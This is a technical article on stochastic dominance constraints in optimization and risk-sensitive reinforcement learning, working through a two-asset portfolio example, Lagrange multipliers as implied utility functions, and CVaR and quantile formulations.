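# Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization and Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning

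## What a stochastic dominance constraint requires

A stochastic dominance constraint limits risk in an optimization problem by comparing whole probability distributions. It allows a decision only if the distribution of its outcomes is at least as good as that of a chosen benchmark. The optimizer then maximizes a separate objective, usually the average outcome, over the allowed decisions.

The two usual ways of limiting risk require inputs that people have trouble supplying. The first requires a utility function, which assigns a worth to every possible outcome. Few people can write theirs down, and a committee would have to agree on one. The second requires a single number that measures risk, such as the variance, and it is hard to justify choosing one measure over another. A dominance constraint instead needs a benchmark, such as a stock index or the plan already in use. Dentcheva and Yi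 (2025), in *Relaxation of stochastic dominance constraints via optimal mass transport*, point out that decision makers can often name a random outcome whose distribution they would accept and for which data already exist.

Comparing distributions is a much older idea than optimizing with them. Dai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, trace it to work in statistics by Mann and Whitney (1947) and Lehmann (1955). Economists took it up in the 1960s as a theory of choice under risk (Quirk and Saposnik, 1962; Hadar and Russell, 1969). Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2003), in *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints*, were the first to make dominance over a benchmark a constraint on the solution. They derived optimality conditions, applied the model to a portfolio problem, and found that the constraint's multiplier is a utility function.

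### First-order and second-order dominance

Suppose an investor has one unit of money to divide between a safe asset that pays 1 for certain and a risky asset that pays 0 or 3 with equal probability. If the investor puts a share x in the risky asset, the portfolio pays 1 − x in the bad case and 1 + 2x in the good case. The benchmark Y, which could be the investor's current fund, pays 0.6 or 1.5 with equal probability, so its mean is 1.05.

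The portfolio's payoff is a random outcome X with known probabilities, and higher values are better. Its distribution function, F_X(η) = P(X ≤ η), gives the probability that X is at or below a threshold η. The quantile function Q_X(p) does the reverse, giving the lowest threshold that X is at or below with probability at least p, so Q_X(0.5) is the median. For the benchmark Y, Q_Y(p) is 0.6 for every p up to one half and 1.5 for every p above it.

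X dominates Y in the first order if X is no more likely than Y to fall at or below any threshold:

F_X(η) ≤ F_Y(η) for every η.

*Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization with S-shaped Utilities* uses the equivalent condition on quantiles, Q_X(p) ≥ Q_Y(p) for every p between 0 and 1. Under either condition, everyone who prefers more to less would rank X at least as high as Y, meaning that E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every nondecreasing utility function u. The constraint compares only the two distributions, so X can still fall below Y on a particular day if a bad outcome for X coincides with a good outcome for Y.

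In the example, the benchmark and each portfolio have two equally likely outcomes, so it is enough to compare worst with worst and best with best. The worst outcomes require 1 − x ≥ 0.6, so x ≤ 0.4. The best outcomes require 1 + 2x ≥ 1.5, so x ≥ 0.25. First-order dominance therefore permits shares from 0.25 to 0.4.

That range excludes some portfolios that most cautious people would prefer to the benchmark, such as a share of 0.2, which pays 0.8 or 1.4. But someone who owes 1.5 tomorrow and has no use for a smaller sum would rather keep the benchmark. Because this person prefers more to less, their objection alone rules out first-order dominance.

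Second-order dominance drops that objector from the electorate. It uses the expected shortfall below a threshold, E[(η − X)₊], which is the average amount by which X misses η, counting zero when X does not miss. (In finance the same phrase often means the average of the worst outcomes, which is a different quantity.) X dominates Y in the second order if

E[(η − X)₊] ≤ E[(η − Y)₊] for every η.

People who prefer more and are risk-averse or risk-neutral agree with this ranking. Their utility functions are nondecreasing and concave, so each further unit adds no more utility than the one before.

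The inequality has to hold at infinitely many thresholds, but for discrete distributions, as Dentcheva and Römisch (2014), in *Stability of optimization problems with stochastic dominance constraints*, note, it is enough to check the benchmark's own outcomes. That leaves two thresholds in the example:

- At η = 0.6 the benchmark never falls short, so the portfolio must not either. Hence x ≤ 0.4.
- At η = 1.5 the benchmark misses by 0.9 half of the time, an expected shortfall of 0.45. For shares below 0.25 the portfolio misses in both cases, by 0.5 + x and by 0.5 − 2x, which averages to 0.5 − x/2. This is at most 0.45 when x ≥ 0.1. For larger shares only the bad case misses, the average is 0.25 + x/2, and the limit is again x = 0.4.

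So second-order dominance permits shares from 0.1 to 0.4.

| Share x | Bad case | Good case | Mean | Second-order dominance | First-order dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.05 | yes | no |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.125 | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | no | no |

In the first row, putting everything in the safe asset fails the constraint even though it carries no risk. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 2001) gives the general reason, which is that an outcome that dominates another in the second order must have at least as high a mean. The sure payment of 1 has a lower mean than the benchmark, so a risk-neutral person would prefer the benchmark. A dominance constraint therefore sets a floor on average performance as well as a limit on risk.

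First-order dominance requires agreement among everyone who prefers more to less, while second-order dominance requires it only among the risk-averse members of that group, so the first implies the second. The sequence continues to third and higher orders, each easier to satisfy than the one before, and *Subdifferentials of Convex Operators Valued in the Space of Integrable Functions* (2025) mentions a generalization to fractional orders.

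### The optimization problem

The general problem is

maximize f(x) subject to X(x) ≽ Y and x ∈ 𝒳,

where x is the decision, 𝒳 the set of available decisions, X(x) the random outcome that a decision produces, Y the benchmark, and ≽ dominance of the chosen order. In the example f(x) is the mean, 1 + x/2, and 𝒳 is the interval from 0 to 1. The mean rises with x, so under either order the solution is the largest permitted share, 0.4.

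The objective does not have to be a mean. *Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization with S-shaped Utilities* (2025) studies investors whose utility functions are not concave and whose wealth must stochastically dominate a benchmark. By contrast, the planner in Dai and colleagues' supply network minimizes expected transport cost, and the uncertain stock of each warehouse must dominate the demand assigned to it.

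Without the constraint, maximizing the mean puts everything in the risky asset, which pays nothing half of the time. The classic correction, from Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory, subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, but it can give a higher score to a portfolio that never pays more and sometimes pays less. For example, the portfolio with x = 0.4 and the benchmark both pay 0.6 in the bad case, and the portfolio pays 1.8 rather than 1.5 in the good case. Yet with a multiple of 2, the portfolio scores only 1.2 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.48, while the benchmark scores 1.05 − 2 × 0.2025 = 0.645, because the extra 0.3 in the good case increases the variance. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński showed that penalizing only deviations below the mean avoids such reversals, provided the penalty's weight is no greater than that of the mean. Even then, as Dai and colleagues note, a better score is necessary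 for dominance but not sufficient.

Another common constraint caps the probability of one bad event, for example by allowing outcomes below 0.5 with a probability of at most 5 percent. Such a rule does not distinguish an outcome of 0.49 from the loss of everything, and it sets no limit at any other threshold. First-order dominance sets a cap at every threshold, with the benchmark determining the permitted probabilities. According to Dentcheva and Yi, second-order dominance can similarly be read as a limit on conditional value at risk (the average of the worst fraction p of outcomes) for every p.

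Usually no decision dominates all the others, so dominance cannot replace the objective. Dominance is a partial order, so it leaves some pairs unranked. (Strictly speaking, it orders distributions and not random outcomes, as *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* (Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa, 2025) explains: two separate coin tosses can have the same distribution without being the same outcome.) In the example, the larger of any two different shares has the higher mean and the lower worst outcome, so neither portfolio dominates the other in either order. Every share from 0 to 1 is therefore undominated, and dominance alone eliminates none of them. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński describe dominance as a model with a continuum of criteria and no simple computational recipe. Fixing a benchmark turns these criteria into a test that a decision passes or fails, and the objective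 f is then used to choose among the decisions that pass.

It is also possible that no share passes the test. If the benchmark's good outcome rises from 1.5 to 2, its mean becomes 1.3. The worst case still requires x ≤ 0.4, but matching the mean now requires x ≥ 0.6, and no share satisfies both. Lakshmanan and colleagues call dominance a tight requirement in practice and say that outcomes meeting it are often difficult to find. For second-order constraints, Dentcheva and Yi propose adding to the objective a penalty for the distance between the decision's distribution and the nearest distribution that dominates the benchmark. Distance is the average amount by which outcomes would have to move. On that measure, the share closest to dominating the new benchmark is 0.5. It pays 0.5 or 2, and only the bad outcome would have to change, rising by 0.1.

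### Policies, fanaticism and paralysis

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Here the decision x can be a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one run, usually with later rewards discounted, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. The return is random, so it can take the place of X(x), and the return of an existing policy can serve as the benchmark. Most learning algorithms have no such constraint. Dai and colleagues observe that decision methods in machine learning mainly maximize expected return, which suits only risk-neutral decision makers.

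Risk neutrality becomes hard to accept when probabilities are tiny and payoffs enormous. It leads to what philosophers call fanaticism, which means preferring an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large payoff to any sure good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it precisely. For any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite V so large that a lottery paying V with probability ε, and otherwise 0, is better than v for certain. Anyone who maximizes expected value without an upper bound on value is committed to this, because V only has to exceed v/ε. If the chance is one in a billion, any prize above a billion beats a sure 1. Wilkinson's opening case is a donor with $2,000, who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics with a minuscule chance of bringing infinitely many happy lives into existence. A bounded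 utility function is one way to avoid fanaticism. But Wilkinson thinks the ways of avoiding it have worse implications than fanaticism itself, so not everyone agrees that a good decision rule must avoid it.

The opposite failure is paralysis, which means rejecting sensible actions because a criterion forbids them or cannot rank them. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) made this charge against the strong form of the precautionary principle, which says that regulators should restrict an activity even when it is unclear that it will do significant harm. Sunstein called the principle "literally paralyzing" because inaction, strict regulation and everything in between all create risks, so the principle forbids them all. A dominance constraint has the same defect if its benchmark is too demanding.

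Dominance can leave options unranked, which risks paralysis when it has to guide choice without a benchmark or an objective. Once V exceeds v/ε, neither of Wilkinson's lotteries has first- or second-order dominance over the other, because the risky one is more likely to pay nothing and the safe one has the lower mean. A rule that only rejects dominated options would allow both. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) calls first-order dominance an extremely modest principle that on its face permits wild extremes of both risk-seeking and risk-aversion. Tarsney nevertheless wants to build on it a general theory of choice that lets people decline the long shot but still requires them to take most of the ordinary gambles that expected value recommends.

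## Second-order constraints and the utility functions they imply

In constrained optimization, every constraint has a multiplier, which measures how much the objective would improve if the constraint were slightly looser. A dominance constraint compares two distributions at every threshold, so its multiplier is a function and not a single number. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński proved in 2003 that for second-order dominance this function is a nondecreasing, concave utility function. The solution therefore looks like the choice of someone with a particular attitude to risk, although nobody had to specify that attitude.

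### From infinitely many thresholds to a few

S_X(η) denotes the expected shortfall E[(η − X)₊]. X dominates Y in the second order if S_X(η) ≤ S_Y(η) for every real number η, so dominance imposes one constraint for each η. The slope of S_X at η is the probability that X is at or below η, which rises from 0 to 1 as η increases, so S_X is convex.

If the benchmark takes only the values y₁ < y₂ < … < y_m, its curve S_Y is made of straight lines that join at those values. This is why checking the benchmark's own outcomes was enough in the example. S_X is convex, so if it is no higher than S_Y at two neighboring values, it cannot rise above the straight line between them. Below y₁ the benchmark's shortfall is zero, and so is that of any X that has no shortfall at y₁. Above y_m, S_Y climbs with slope 1, the steepest slope possible, so S_X cannot rise above it if it is no higher at y_m. This reduction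 to the benchmark's values works for any distribution of X. *Exact penalization, level function method, and modified cutting-plane method for stochastic programs* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2013) traces it to the 2003 paper.

The theory also depends on convexity. The term (η − X)₊ is convex and nonincreasing in X. So if the outcome is a linear or concave function of the decision, as a portfolio's payoff is, any weighted average of two permitted decisions is also permitted. First-order constraints lack this property, which is one reason they are harder to compute with.

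### How the multiplier becomes a utility function

To form the Lagrangian, attach a multiplier μᵢ ≥ 0 to each threshold ηᵢ and add the weighted slack to the objective, here the mean:

L = E[X] + Σ μᵢ (E[(ηᵢ − Y)₊] − E[(ηᵢ − X)₊]).

Now collect the multipliers into one function,

u(t) = −Σ μᵢ (ηᵢ − t)₊,

and the Lagrangian becomes

L = E[X] + E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)].

Each piece −(ηᵢ − t)₊ rises with slope 1 up to the threshold ηᵢ and is zero beyond it, so it is nondecreasing and concave. Since the weights are nonnegative, the weighted sum u is also nondecreasing and concave. Its slope at t is the total weight on thresholds above t. With a continuum of thresholds, the weights form a measure μ and an integral replaces the sum. Dentcheva and Römisch (2013), in *Stability and Sensitivity of Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization Models*, carry out the same construction for every order from the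 second upward.

Because E[u(Y)] does not depend on the decision, maximizing L is the same as maximizing the expected value of v(t) = t + u(t), where the term t comes from the objective and u(t) comes from the constraint. At the optimal multipliers, v is the implied utility function.

In the running example, the portfolio pays 1 − x or 1 + 2x, the benchmark pays 0.6 or 1.5, and the best permitted share is 0.4, with a mean of 1.2. We can recover this answer from the Lagrangian by putting a multiplier of 1 on the single threshold η = 1. This threshold is not one of the benchmark's outcomes, but the constraint holds at every threshold, so any of them may have a positive multiplier. With this multiplier, u(t) = −(1 − t)₊, and the implied utility has slope 2 below 1 and slope 1 above it, so a unit lost below 1 counts twice as much as a unit gained above 1.

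The portfolio misses 1 by x half of the time, an expected shortfall of x/2. The benchmark misses it by 0.4 half of the time, an expected shortfall of 0.2. So

L = (1 + x/2) − x/2 + 0.2 = 1.2

for every share from 0 to 1. The maximum of the Lagrangian equals the best mean that the constraint allows.

Other multipliers on the same threshold give higher maxima. With a multiplier of μ, the Lagrangian is 1 + x/2 − μx/2 + 0.2μ. Its maximum is 1.5 at μ = 0 and 1.35 at μ = 0.5, both with everything in the risky asset, and 1.4 at μ = 2, with everything in the safe asset. Each maximum is an upper limit on the mean of a dominating portfolio, because the Lagrangian adds μ times the constraint's slack to the mean, and a dominating portfolio's slack is never negative. The lowest upper limit is 1.2, at μ = 1, and the portfolio with x = 0.4 attains it.

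### Optimality and duality

For a general concave objective f, the Lagrangian is L(x, u) = f(x) + E[u(X(x))] − E[u(Y)]. Suppose that the problem meets a regularity condition called uniform dominance, explained below. If x̂ is an optimal decision, the optimality theorem guarantees a nondecreasing concave function û such that

1. x̂ maximizes L(x, û) over all available decisions, including those that violate the dominance constraint, and
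2. E[û(X(x̂))] = E[û(Y)].

Conversely, if x̂ meets the dominance constraint and some û of this kind satisfies both conditions, then x̂ is optimal. This holds even without uniform dominance, because any decision x that meets the constraint has E[û(X(x))] ≥ E[û(Y)], so f(x) ≤ L(x, û) ≤ L(x̂, û) = f(x̂).

The second condition means that only thresholds at which the two shortfalls are equal can have positive weight. In the running example, this condition alone determines the solution. Every share maximizes the Lagrangian, so someone with the implied utility function would be indifferent among them, but E[u(X)] = −x/2 equals E[u(Y)] = −0.2 only at x = 0.4. Knowing the implied utility function is therefore not always enough to recover the decision.

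For each u, L has a maximum over x. If uniform dominance holds, the duality theorem implies that the smallest of these maxima equals the optimal value of the original problem.

Reversing the order of the two steps shows why concave utility functions of every shape are involved. Suppose the decision is fixed first and an adversary then chooses u to minimize L. If the decision fails to dominate the benchmark, some u gives it a lower expected utility than the benchmark, and scaling up that u lowers L without limit. If the decision does dominate, the adversary cannot push L below f(x), its value at u = 0. Dai and colleagues therefore describe the problem as robust optimization over utilities, in which the solution must be preferable to the benchmark under the worst utility function in the set. Because strong duality holds, the order of the two steps does not affect the value.

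*Optimality and duality theory for stochastic optimization problems with nonlinear dominance constraints* (Dentcheva and Ruszczynski, 2004) develops the same theory by adding an auxiliary random outcome Z, which is chosen along with the decision x. Z must dominate the benchmark and must not exceed X(x) in any scenario. The optimum stays the same because Z can equal X(x), and any outcome at least as large as Z in every scenario also dominates the benchmark.

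The constraint X(x) ≥ Z has its own multiplier θ, with one value for each scenario. Maximizing over Z makes θ equal to the slope of u at the outcome in that scenario. In the running example, where u bends at 1, θ is 1 in the bad case and 0 in the good case. The remaining problem is to choose x to maximize E[X] + E[θX], which counts the bad case double. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The Lagrangian was flat because, under these weights, the risky asset's average payoff is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the same as the safe asset's.

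Splitting also helps with computation because it puts the decision and the benchmark in separate subproblems linked only by θ. The decomposition methods in the 2004 paper are based on this separation.

### What uniform dominance requires, and what fails without it

Uniform dominance holds if some available decision has an expected shortfall that is smaller than the benchmark's by at least a fixed positive amount at every threshold under comparison. Dentcheva and Römisch identify it as Slater's condition, the standard requirement in convex optimization that some point satisfy the constraints strictly.

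Uniform dominance cannot hold over the whole real line. As Sun and colleagues point out, the shortfall of the benchmark is zero at or below the benchmark's lowest outcome, and no decision can have a negative shortfall. The general theory therefore compares shortfalls only for thresholds η in an interval [a, b], with a above that outcome. In the running example, a share of 0.25 pays 0.75 or 1.5. Its shortfall is 0.075 smaller than the benchmark's at every threshold in [0.8, 1.5], so uniform dominance holds on that interval.

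A closed, bounded interval is also useful because the slack is a continuous function on it, and the multipliers for such functions are measures, which the construction of u requires. On an unbounded range, some multipliers cannot be represented by measures, so it may not be possible to construct a utility function from the multiplier.

Restricting the thresholds loosens the constraint. This makes no difference in the running example, where the thresholds from 0.8 to 1.5 still permit exactly the shares from 0.1 to 0.4. It does matter for a gamble that pays 1.5 with probability 0.999 and −99.2 otherwise. The gamble's expected shortfall below 0.8 is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, the same as the benchmark's, and its shortfall is smaller than the benchmark's at every higher threshold. It therefore satisfies the restricted constraint, but it violates the full one because the benchmark never pays less than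 0.6 and the gamble can.

The implied utility function has a corresponding defect because it is linear below a, so it reflects no extra aversion to deeper losses. When rare disasters are the concern, the choice of a is therefore a substantive decision about risk.

The problem is a linear program if the benchmark takes finitely many values, there are finitely many scenarios, and the payoffs and other constraints are linear in the decision. Linear programs have multipliers without Slater's condition, so the running example needs no restriction on its thresholds. The condition still fails at 0.6, so the set of optimal multipliers has no upper limit. Any multiplier of 1 or more on that threshold supports the solution, because a share below 0.4 has no shortfall there to penalize.

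With nonlinear payoffs a multiplier may not exist at all. Suppose the benchmark pays 1 for certain and an activity at level x, between 0 and 1, pays 1 − x² or 1 + x with equal probability. Dominance forbids any outcome below 1, so the only permitted level is x = 0, with a mean of 1. Put a multiplier μ on the threshold 1, and the Lagrangian is

L = 1 + (x − x²)/2 − μx²/2.

Near zero, x is much larger than x², so a small positive x raises L above 1 whatever μ is. The maximum is 1 + 1/(8(1 + μ)), which approaches 1 as μ grows but never reaches it. Spreading finite weight over other thresholds does not bring the maximum down to 1 either. A supporting utility function would need an infinitely steep drop just below 1, and no nondecreasing concave function with finite values on both sides has such a drop.

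In the same example, a small error in estimating the benchmark could have a large effect on the answer. If the benchmark pays 0.9999 instead of 1, the activity can run at x = 0.01 and the mean rises by almost 0.005, about fifty times the change in the benchmark. If it pays 1.0001, no level of the activity satisfies the constraint. Dentcheva and Römisch prove that under uniform dominance, and with some regularity of the payoffs, small errors in the distributions change the optimal value at most in proportion to the size of the errors.

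Two methods can restore Slater's condition without dropping thresholds. One, which Sun and colleagues attribute to Hu, Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra, allows every shortfall to exceed the benchmark's by a small ε. Sun and colleagues instead rewrite the constraint for problems with finitely many scenarios. Slater's condition fails in the original constraint because (·)₊ turns every surplus into zero. Their version takes the largest weighted sum of η − X over all nonempty sets of scenarios, which can be negative when X exceeds η in every scenario. At η = 0.6, a share of 0.25 then gives −0.075 instead of 0, which provides the slack that Slater's condition requires. Their sufficient condition is that some decision dominates the benchmark in the first order and always yields more than the benchmark's worst outcome. The activity with squared losses does not meet it, since no level of that activity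 always yields more than 1.

The size of the multipliers also matters for methods that replace the constraint with a penalty. Dentcheva and Yi describe their transport-distance penalty as exact when the benchmark is achievable, meaning that it gives the solution of the constrained problem. In the running example, the distance at a share x above 0.4 is (x − 0.4)/2. The best share is 0.4 if the penalty weight is above 1, but a weight below 1 puts the whole sum in the risky asset, and this threshold is the multiplier found earlier. In the example with squared losses, the distance is x²/2 and no finite weight is enough to give the constrained solution.

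### Several utility functions for one solution

The bend at 1 was a convenient choice. At x = 0.4 the portfolio pays 0.6 or 1.8, and its expected shortfall equals the benchmark's at every threshold up to 1.5. A multiplier of 1 on any threshold from 0.6 to 1.5, or a total weight of 1 spread over several of them, again gives a Lagrangian whose maximum is 1.2. The implied utility function can bend sharply at 0.7 or at 1.4, or curve gently over the whole range. These functions assign different utilities to an outcome of 1.2, for example, but they all support the same portfolio.

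Dentcheva and Römisch call an optimal multiplier a shadow utility because it determines how the optimal value changes when the distributions change. Lowering the benchmark's bad outcome from 0.6 to 0.59 reduces E[u(Y)] by 0.005 under the function that bends at 1, so the Lagrangian's maximum rises to 1.205. The constrained problem has the same optimal value, since the largest permitted share is now 0.41.

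When there are several shadow utilities, their forecasts can differ, though each is an upper bound on the new optimum. If the benchmark's good outcome falls from 1.5 to 1.49, the utility that bends at 1 implies no change in the optimum, and the one that bends at 1.5 implies a gain of 0.005. The first forecast is correct, because the bad outcome still limits the share to 0.4.

The multiplier also depends on how the constraint is written. *Portfolio Optimization with Risk Control by Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2010) shows that the quantile form of the same constraint leads to rank-dependent utilities, which reweight probabilities instead of outcomes.

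### Whether the implied utility is a preference

The implied utility function depends on the available options as well as the benchmark. In the running example, the benchmark determines where the bend can lie, and the terms of the risky asset determine how sharp it is. If the benchmark instead pays 0.8 or 1.3, the best share falls to 0.2 and the bend must lie between 0.8 and 1.3, but a multiplier of 1 still supports the solution.

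If the benchmark is the original one but a rule caps the risky share at 0.3, the best portfolio pays 0.7 or 1.6, and its shortfall is strictly smaller than the benchmark's at every threshold above 0.6. A multiplier of zero supports this portfolio, so the implied attitude is risk neutrality. The implied attitude changed because the cap replaced the dominance constraint as the limit on the risky share, not because the investor became bolder.

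Changing the risky asset's good payoff from 3 has a larger effect. With the bend still at 1, the table compares the constrained choice with that of an investor whose utility function stays fixed, with slope 2 below 1 and slope 1 above it.

| Good payoff of the risky asset | Best share under the constraint | Mean | Implied slope below 1 | Share chosen with a fixed slope of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
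| 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2 | any |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 10 | 1 |

As the prize grows, the constrained investor keeps the same share, and the implied utility becomes just steep enough below 1 to offset the attraction of the larger prize. The investor with the fixed utility switches from investing nothing to investing everything when the payoff passes 3. Making the fixed slope steeper only moves the switching point. A utility with a bend at 0.6 and slope 10 below it would support a share of 0.4 in all four rows, but it would fail for a payoff above 11. No single utility function of this form that is linear above its bend reproduces the constrained choice for every prize.

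There is also a general reason why no fixed utility function can represent the rule. *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2012) derives expected utility from two classical axioms about a complete ranking of lotteries. One, the Archimedean axiom, implies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A mixed with a small enough chance of C is still better than B.

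Suppose a ranking places every option that dominates the benchmark above every option that does not, and orders the dominating options by their means. Let A be the portfolio with x = 0.4, B the portfolio with x = 0.25, and C a certain payment of zero. The ranking places A above B and B above C. A lottery that gives C with probability δ and A otherwise has an expected shortfall below 0.6 of at least 0.6δ, while the benchmark's is zero. The lottery therefore fails the constraint for every positive δ and ranks below B. This violates the continuity axiom, so no expected utility function represents the ranking.

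This strictness is part of the appeal of a dominance constraint, but it could also rule out nearly every action, because few real actions carry no chance of an outcome worse than the benchmark's worst. Starting the comparison at a threshold above that worst outcome allows small risks, but it also admits gambles like the one with the −99.2 payoff.

The 2012 paper explains why utility functions appear in both theories. It obtains them by separating convex sets with a linear function of the probability distribution, and such a function is an expected utility. Lagrange multipliers come from the same kind of separation. In expected utility theory, the function represents a whole ranking of lotteries, whereas the multiplier supports one solution of one problem. The implied utility is therefore best understood as valuing gains and losses at the chosen decision, and it can change when the available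 options change. This also applies when the decision is an agent's policy, so a utility function recovered after training in one environment may not describe what the same constraint would require in another.

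## The same constraint in quantiles, and its rank-dependent dual

The second-order constraint above limits how far outcomes fall below each threshold on average. An equivalent version requires the average of the worst 10 percent of outcomes to be at least as high as the benchmark's, and likewise for every other fraction. Both versions permit the same decisions, but the threshold multiplier is used to value an outcome by its size, while the fraction multiplier is used to weight it by its rank from worst to best.

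### The integrated quantile function

The integrated quantile function adds up the quantiles of X from 0 to p:

G_X(p) = ∫₀ᵖ Q_X(t) dt.

At p = 1 the curve equals the mean. The benchmark in the running example equals 0.6 or 1.5 with equal probability, so G_Y has slope 0.6 until it reaches 0.3 at p = 1/2, and then slope 1.5 until it reaches the mean of 1.05 at p = 1. Quantiles never decrease as p grows, so the curve is always convex.

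For positive outcomes, dividing G_X by the mean gives the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show what share of total income the poorest fraction p of a population receives. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński's *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models* (2002) calls G_X itself the absolute Lorenz curve. For a guaranteed outcome, G_X is a straight line from zero to the mean, and for a risky outcome with the same mean, it sags below that line. The largest vertical gap between the line and the curve is the average deviation below the mean, which is 0.225 for the benchmark.

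Ogryczak and Ruszczyński proved that X dominates Y in the second order exactly when G_X(p) ≥ G_Y(p) for every p from 0 to 1. Their proof links the curve to the expected shortfall S_X(η) = E[(η − X)₊] through the formula

G_X(p) = max over η of [pη − S_X(η)].

The expression in brackets has slope p − P(X ≤ η), so it stops rising when η reaches the p-quantile. There, S_X(η) is the integral of η − Q_X(t) from 0 to p, and subtracting it from pη leaves G_X(p). If the shortfall of X is at most that of Y at every η, the expression is always at least as large for X as for Y, so its maximum is too. The converse follows in the same way from S_X(η) = max over p of [pη − G_X(p)].

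X can dominate the benchmark even if some of its quantiles are lower. The portfolio with a share of 0.1 pays 0.9 or 1.2, so its upper quantile is below the benchmark's 1.5. It still dominates because its curve is at 0.45 when p = 1/2, above the benchmark's 0.3, and both curves end at the same mean, 1.05.

### CVaR at every level

Dividing G_X(p) by p gives the average of the worst fraction p of outcomes, which is CVaR at level p. X therefore dominates Y in the second order exactly when

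CVaR_p(X) ≥ CVaR_p(Y) for every p between 0 and 1, including 1.

Higher values are better here, but finance texts usually apply CVaR to losses, which reverses the inequality. As p approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst outcome, and at p = 1 it equals the mean.

With discrete outcomes, the worst fraction can include part of an outcome's probability. The worst 75 percent of the benchmark consists of all the cases that pay 0.6 and half of those that pay 1.5, and it averages 0.9. Averaging all outcomes at or below the 75 percent quantile would include every case and give 1.05. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) calls the correct tail average "expected shortfall" and uses "conditional value at risk" for the cruder calculation, so readers of this literature need to check how each paper defines these terms.

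### The sorted-sum test

Suppose X and Y each have n equally likely outcomes, sorted from worst to best as x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ and y₁ ≤ … ≤ yₙ. Both curves are straight between multiples of 1/n, so it is enough to compare them at those points. X dominates Y in the second order exactly when

x₁ + … + x_j ≥ y₁ + … + y_j for every j from 1 to n.

The test needs only sorting and addition, which makes it convenient for learning algorithms that compare sampled returns.

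Let X pay 3, 4, 9 or 10 and Y pay 2, 6, 7 or 9, each with probability 1/4.

| Number of worst outcomes | Sum for X | Sum for Y | CVaR of X | CVaR of Y | X passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 3.5 | 4 | no |
| 3 | 16 | 15 | 5.33 | 5 | yes |
| 4 | 26 | 24 | 6.5 | 6 | yes |

X has a better worst outcome and a higher mean than Y, but its worst half is worse. The gap changes linearly between the levels in the table, so X fails only for p between 37.5 and 62.5 percent. A single CVaR limit at 5 or 75 percent would miss the failure. The failure matters to someone who needs 6 and has no use for more, because X falls short of 6 by 1.25 on average and Y by 1.

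*A Solver for Problems with Second-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (Zverovich, Mitra and Fábián, 2013) measures how close X comes to dominating the benchmark Y by the largest constant ϑ for which X dominates Y + ϑ. This constant is the smallest value of X's CVaR minus Y's across all levels. In the table it is −0.5, so X would dominate Y if every outcome of Y were 0.5 lower.

Sorting complicates optimization because the order of the scenarios can change with the decision. But the sum of the j worst outcomes is also the smallest sum over any j scenarios. Each sorted-sum condition is therefore equivalent to one inequality for every set of j scenarios, and these inequalities are linear if the payoffs are. Across all j, there are 15 such sets for four scenarios and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Zverovich and colleagues add the inequalities only as needed. Their method solves the problem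 with a few inequalities, sorts the outcomes of the solution, finds the level with the largest CVaR violation and adds the inequality for the scenarios responsible. In the example, the new inequality would require a total payoff of at least 8 in the two scenarios where X now pays 3 and 4.

Unequal probabilities complicate the test. Suppose an option pays 0.2 with probability 0.1 and 1.5 otherwise, while the running benchmark pays 0.6 or 1.5. The benchmark's curve bends only at p = 1/2, and the option has the higher CVaR both there and at p = 1. Yet the option's worst tenth averages 0.2, against 0.6 for the benchmark. The test must therefore include the levels at which the option's own curve bends, and in an optimization problem those levels depend on the decision. The threshold version avoids this problem because checking at the benchmark's outcomes is always enough. Lakshmanan and colleagues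 prove that a finite set of critical levels is enough to verify dominance, but these levels depend on both distributions.

### Multipliers that weight ranks

To build the Lagrangian, attach a multiplier νᵢ ≥ 0 to each level pᵢ and add the weighted slack to the mean:

Φ = E[X] + Σ νᵢ (G_X(pᵢ) − G_Y(pᵢ)).

The quantile at rank t contributes to G_X(pᵢ) whenever pᵢ is above t. Its total extra weight is therefore the sum of the multipliers on levels above t, which is the slope of

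w(t) = Σ νᵢ min(t, pᵢ).

The Lagrangian becomes

Φ = ∫₀¹ Q_X(t) (1 + w′(t)) dt − ∫₀¹ Q_Y(t) w′(t) dt.

The function w is nondecreasing and concave, so the worst ranks receive the most weight. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2006), in *Inverse stochastic dominance constraints and rank dependent expected utility theory*, proved that the multipliers of the quantile constraint are rank-dependent utility functions of this kind. Ruszczyński (2014), in *Dynamic Risk-Averse Optimization*, states an optimality theorem that matches the expected-utility version. Its Lagrangian is Φ, and it replaces expected utilities with totals of quantiles weighted by the slope of w.

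In the running example, a multiplier of 1 on the level p = 1/2 is enough. The portfolio's worst half pays 1 − x, so

Φ = (1 + x/2) + (1 − x)/2 − 0.3 = 1.2

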